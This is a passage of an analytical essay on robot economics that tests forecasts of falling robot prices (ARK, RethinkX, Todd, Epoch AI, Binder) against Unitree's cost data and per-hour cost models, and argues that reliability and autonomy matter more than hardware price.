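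The same calculation for humanoids depends on what counts as past production. Unitree's cumulative humanoid sales rose from 417 to 5,632 during 2025, almost four doublings, while the unit cost fell by 23%, which gives a learning rate of only 7%. Using the selling price instead would give 11%, but that would count the thinner margin as learning. Unitree's humanoids also share parts with its four-legged robots, which is one reason the company could build them cheaply from the start. If the two kinds count as one product, cumulative sales doubled only 1.7 times and the learning rate is 15%, close to the rate for the four-legged robots.

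Labour costs are a further check, and are closer to what Wright measured in aircraft factories. Unitree's direct labour cost per robot sold, across both kinds, fell 31%, from about 2,800 yuan in 2024 to 1,900 in 2025. It fell even though humanoids, which have more joints to assemble, rose from 5% to 18% of robots sold. Unitree attributes the drop to more standardised work and more practised workers. Assembly is still mostly manual, and the company's production machinery was worth only 11 million yuan at the end of 2025, so automation could reduce labour costs further. But direct labour is only 8% of production costs, so large reductions would have to come from the parts.

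## Forecasts of physical automation built on falling robot prices

*Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (Korus, 2017), a well-known forecast that the investment firm ARK updated in 2019, predicted that by 2025 an industrial robot would cost less than $11,000 and annual sales would reach 3.4 million, up from about 380,000 in 2017. Factories actually installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, and the average price in 2024 was about $31,000.

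### ARK's forecast for 2025

Korus applied Wright's law to past production and prices and found a learning rate of about 50%. Prices had halved in a decade while the gross margins of listed robot makers stayed fairly stable, which suggests that costs had fallen too. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) expected a price of about $24,000 because material costs would slow the decline. Korus replied that 3D printing could cut material use by up to 75%. The sales forecast came from how demand had responded to price in the 2010s, and Korus thought that better AI could push sales above it.

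ARK started from a price of $31,000 in 2015, according to Asian Robotics Review's *Asian Future*. At a learning rate of 50%, one and a half doublings of cumulative output would cut that price to $11,000. At 20%, they would cut it only to about $22,000. BCG's figure of $24,000 corresponds to a learning rate of about 16% over the same doublings.

The doublings in cumulative robot sales did happen, so ARK's error was in the learning rate. ARK Invest's *Robotics*, a 2026 presentation, counts seven million industrial robots sold since the 1960s. The IFR assumes a 12-year service life, so the five million now in use are roughly those installed since 2014, and about 4.5 million of them were installed after 2015. That leaves 2.5 million sold by the end of 2015, which means cumulative sales have since doubled one and a half times.

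However, comparing $11,000 with $31,000 overstates the error, because ARK's prices were about 30% below the IFR's averages. The IFR average was $44,000 in 2015 and had fallen by 31% by 2024. The same fall from ARK's starting price gives about $21,500, close to BCG's figure. Korus does not say whether the forecast allowed for inflation. If it did, the comparable outcome is about $16,000. Both figures still understate the error, because part of the fall came from a shift towards smaller robots and Chinese buyers.

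A 50% learning rate should have looked suspicious from the start, since *How quickly could robots scale up?*, by the writer Benjamin Todd, gives estimates of 5% to 40% for other industries. The rate may be so high because industrial robots are an old product whose cumulative output doubles slowly. If the price halves over a decade in which cumulative output doubles once, the formula gives 50%, even if cheaper computers caused most of the fall.

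The sales forecast was further off, by a factor of more than five. It was also circular, because the price drop depended on much higher sales, which in turn depended on the price drop. Such a loop can occur, but an error in either forecast carries over into the other. Steady growth in annual sales from 380,000 to 3.4 million would have added about 13 million robots between 2016 and 2025, or 2.7 doublings of cumulative production. Unless ARK counted past production differently, its learning rate would then have put the price at about $5,000, less than half its own forecast, and a price that low should have raised sales even further.

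Buyers responded much less to falling prices than the loop required. Between 2018 and 2024 the average price fell by 21% and installations rose by 28%, so the market grew only from $16.5 billion to $16.7 billion. ARK's figures implied a market of about $37 billion in 2025.

ARK Invest changed its forecasts several times. Its original article predicted a 65% fall in price, according to Knab's *Industrial robot cost decline as technology is set*, and its 2019 update predicted 50–60%. ARK also cut its sales forecast from 4.3 million, in *ARK Disrupt Issue 148* (2018), to 3.4 million. Then, in April 2019, its *UC Berkeley Uses Artificial Intelligence and 3D Printing to Collapse the Cost* suggested that the firm's forecasts might need to be more aggressive. Researchers at Berkeley thought they could produce a two-armed robot for $5,000, while Baxter, a commercial one, had cost $25,000 in 2012.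 ARK calculated a 20% annual decline from these figures, but it was comparing the price of a product on sale with the expected cost of a laboratory design.

An earlier forecast, ARK Invest's *Could Deep Learning Grow the Robotics Market Ten-Fold (or More)?* (2016), looks far more cautious. It predicted that the cost of industrial robots would halve to roughly $100,000 within ten years. This seems to be the price of a whole system. By 2018 ARK already estimated that getting a caged robot running cost $100,000, split fairly evenly between the robot, the programming and engineering, and the safety barriers. BCG gave similar figures for a spot-welding system, with the cost falling from $133,000 in 2014 to $103,000 by 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots replacing human factory workers at faster pace* (2015). That is a 23% fall, and ARK may have arrived at BCG's "$24,000" by taking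 the same percentage off its own $31,000.

In ARK's 2018 breakdown, the robot itself cost $28,000. If its price had fallen to $11,000 and nothing else had changed, the whole system would still have cost $83,000. ARK expected collaborative robots, which work beside people without a cage and are easier to program, to cut the other costs too. Collaborative robots made up about 3% of installations in 2018, according to the IFR, and about 10% of shipments by 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*. This growth has not produced the surge in total robot sales that ARK expected.

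### From purchase price to cost per productive hour

An employer deciding between a robot and a worker needs to know what an hour of useful work costs:

hourly cost = (price + service) ÷ (years × scheduled hours per year × utilisation) + operator cost

Utilisation is the share of scheduled time in which the robot actually works. Knuhtsen and colleagues make this comparison for Unitree's G1 humanoid. They assume a price of $27,300, a two-year life with no resale value, a service contract at 15% of the price each year, and two shifts a day. Because the robot has to stop regularly to cool, they put its utilisation at 50–67%. With 250 working days of 16 hours, the hardware costs:

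| | 67% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Price plus two years' service | $35,490 | $35,490 |
| Productive hours in two years | 5,333 | 4,000 |
| Hardware cost per productive hour | $6.70 | $8.90 |

Halving the robot's price would save $3.30 an hour at the higher utilisation. If the robot wore out after one year instead of two, the hourly cost would rise by about $5, so durability matters more than a large discount.

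The operator matters even more. Knuhtsen and colleagues assume full teleoperation. If an operator paid $15 an hour waits while the robot cools, each productive hour requires an hour and a half of pay, or $22.50, and the total cost per productive hour is about $29. If the operator can switch to another robot during the pause, the total falls to about $22. This saves more than twice as much as halving the robot's price. If the operator is paid $30 an hour, even a free robot would not be cheaper than a worker on the same pay.

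Knuhtsen and colleagues find that the G1 now costs less than the $30 an hour they assume for human labour, but only on one task. The robot takes plastic totes weighing 2–4 kg from mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor belt. Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility, moved 66 totes an hour in a demonstration, and companies using G1s reported the same rate. This pace is acceptable because a person doing the job spends much of the time waiting for machines. If a worker could move 132 totes an hour, the robot would have to cost less than $15 an hour to compete.

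The listed costs also leave out installation, and every $10,000 spent on it would add about $1.90 per productive hour over two years. Agility supplies software that coordinates its robots with the warehouse's own system, and it takes a more thorough approach to safety. A buyer of G1s would have to find both elsewhere. Some of the assumptions are cautious, since service contracts for industrial equipment usually cost 5–10% a year. Knuhtsen and colleagues call their numbers early-stage. They think more than 250 Unitree humanoids are now doing paid work, most of them under remote control.

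A cost model from the newsletter General Robots gives an idea of what autonomy would be worth. In the model, a robot costs $26,000 a year to run, while a worker paid $30 an hour for six eight-hour shifts a week costs $74,880. Over the same hours, the robot costs about $10.40 an hour. Supervision accounts for only $2,000 a year, or 80 cents an hour, which is possible only if the robot rarely needs help.

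### Long-range forecasts

The research group RethinkX predicts that robot labour will cost less than $1 an hour before 2035 and less than 10 cents before 2045. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) bases this on an experience curve (Wright's law) and on robots eventually building other robots. In its central example, a robot with a lifetime cost of $10,000 works 22 hours a day for five years, or about 40,000 hours, which comes to 25 cents an hour before electricity and maintenance.

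The 25-cent figure depends more on assuming that the robot lasts longer, hardly ever stops and needs no service than on its lower price. A $10,000 robot with the G1's service contract, working hours and two-year life would cost $2.40 an hour, compared with the G1's $6.70. Those assumptions cut the $2.40 by a further factor of ten, and an experience curve for manufacturing cost is not evidence for them.

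RethinkX's evidence for the price decline is also weak. It cites a leading manufacturer, evidently Unitree, whose average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, but nearly all of that fall came out of Unitree's profit. *Near-zero cost labor*, by Seba, Dorr and Libby, gave an earlier RethinkX estimate that robot labour would start at $2 to $10 an hour in 2025 and become ten times cheaper every eight years. The G1's hourly hardware cost falls within that range, but only if the operator's pay is excluded.

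RethinkX's claims about economic growth depend much less on price. In *How much should we invest in humanoid robotics?*, Dorr calculates that 168 million robots would double America's workforce and raise GDP by about $16 trillion, at a cost of $840 billion a year if each robot costs $20,000 and lasts four years. Doubling the price would add $840 billion a year, but if each robot did only a tenth of a person's work, the GDP gain would shrink to about $1.6 trillion. Dorr also assumes each robot would add as much to GDP as the average worker, although 168 million extra workers would need more machines, buildings and materials to be that productive.

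ARK's forecasts have also come to rely less on price. In 2024 it valued the potential market for humanoids at $24 trillion a year. Korus (2024), in *How ARK Is Thinking About Humanoid Robotics*, estimated that a $16,000 humanoid would pay off if it raised productivity by little more than 5%, and called the speed of progress in AI software the biggest question. By 2026 ARK had raised its market estimate to $26 trillion, half from manufacturing and half from housework. For manufacturing, it multiplies $32 trillion of output by a 100% rise in productivity and assumes that robot suppliers collect 35% of the gain. For housework, it values 2.3 hours a day of unpaid work by 2.8 billion people at half an average wage of $12 an hour. These inputs give about $11 trillion and $14 trillion rather than $13 trillion each, and neither calculation includes the price of a robot. The total is an estimate of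 what capable robots would be worth, so it cannot show when they will arrive.

ARK extrapolates from self-driving cars to estimate when humanoid robots could match human performance. It estimates that a humanoid's work is 200,000 times as complex as a robotaxi's, and extends the relation between Tesla's computing power and the performance of its driving software. TK (2026), in *Robotics*, concludes that Tesla's Optimus could match human performance by the end of the decade, provided that computing and hardware keep improving. An error in the complexity ratio would change that date, and cheaper motors would not offset the change.

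Todd's estimate uses Wright's law, starting with humanoids at $100,000 each and production of perhaps 10,000 a year. If each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, lowers it to about $10,000. A robot that works around the clock for three years then costs 40 cents an hour, and maintenance roughly doubles that. Running the AI might cost another $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects that cost to become negligible within six years.

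Unitree's average production cost, about $8,500 in 2025, is already below the $10,000 that Todd expected after ten doublings. Its robots are small and weak, so this does not fulfil the forecast, but it shows that a humanoid can reach that figure without a surge in demand. Todd's scenario requires robots that can substitute for workers, and he expects lower demand if they perform badly at first.

On that condition, Todd thinks converted car factories might make a billion robots a year within five years. Todd bases this estimate on weight. The industry makes 135 billion kg of cars a year, and a robot weighs about 80 kg. A critic replying to the post objected that precise joints are much harder to make than cars, and that moving from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years.

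In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) examined the supply of robot parts. The scarcest are precision gearboxes. A typical humanoid in their analysis needs six of the planetary type, and world output is about three million a year, enough for 500,000 robots if no other industry used any. A billion robots would need 2,000 times that output. But the gearboxes are easier to make than computer chips, and supply could grow 10- to 30-fold after a sudden jump in demand. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think humanoid production could clearly reach 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. They assume that robots have become able to do most manual work and that money is not a constraint, so robot prices do not affect the result.

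*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that physical output could double about once a year if AI did all the work. The estimate uses American data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Robots and computer chips are such a small part of total output that a tenfold rise in their cost would barely slow the growth. Binder also expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. Robots might therefore become more expensive in the early years even as production grew rapidly, whereas a simple experience curve predicts that prices fall as production grows.

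A rough test of how much each conclusion depends on cheap robots is to make them ten times as expensive:

| Forecast | Cost assumed | Result if robots cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| RethinkX, hourly cost | $10,000 over the robot's life | $2.50 an hour instead of 25 cents; the $1 target fails, but robots still undercut most wages in rich countries |
| ARK, $26 trillion market | None | No change to the calculation |
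| Todd, running cost | $10,000 | About $8 an hour with maintenance, still below most wages in rich countries |
| Denain and Rivière, production | None | No change, since they assume unlimited demand |
| Binder, growth | $30,000 | Output still doubles in about a year |

All five forecasts assume a robot that can do a person's work with little or no human help. None of their conclusions holds if the robot needs a full-time operator, whatever the hardware costs.

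### AI, reliability and integration

The IFR forecasts steadier growth, from 655,000 industrial robots in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. This does not directly contradict the other forecasts, because it covers factory arms and does not assume a sudden leap in ability. But if Denain and Rivière's scenario came true, makers would be producing more humanoids than industrial arms within about a year of 2029. Deloitte is a little more optimistic, forecasting one million industrial robots a year by 2030. It attributes the growth to labour shortages and better AI, and assumes that prices will fall by only about 3% a year. It expects growth to stay modest unless data quality, integration and cyber security improve.

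Binder argues that control, not hardware, has been the main obstacle to physical automation for decades, and that cheaper arms do little to solve this problem. Industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human ones, but engineers had to program every motion at great expense. People have also done skilled work by controlling remote manipulators since the late 1940s.

Robot control needs training data, which is scarce. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), Meta trained its Llama language model on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, while a leading collection of robot data, Open X-Embodiment, has about one million recorded episodes. Tokens and episodes can't be compared directly, but robot developers have nothing like the internet's supply of text. TK points out that collecting data in the field is circular, because a robot must already fail rarely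 before it can gather much useful data. Lower prices let a laboratory buy more robots to collect data, but they do not make a robot reliable enough to leave running.

In a 2025 article, SemiAnalysis wrote that industrial work often requires about 99.99% accuracy. A robot that moves 66 totes an hour with 99% accuracy fails about once every hour and a half, so someone has to stay nearby. At 99.99%, it fails about once every 150 hours, and one person could look after many robots.

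Recent results suggest that this limit is loosening. TK reports that humanoids from the American company Figure sorted nearly 250,000 packages in more than 200 hours of continuous autonomous work, without a hardware failure. That is much stronger evidence that robots can automate package sorting than another price cut would be. It is less clear whether customers can repeat it cheaply. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* looks for evidence in contract renewals, utilisation, how often humans intervene, and the costs of maintenance and integration. Even robots that work well can spread slowly. An interviewee in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* describes a robot company that had grown a great deal after six years but was still not everywhere, probably because its machines needed engineering work and human maintenance and earned thin margins.
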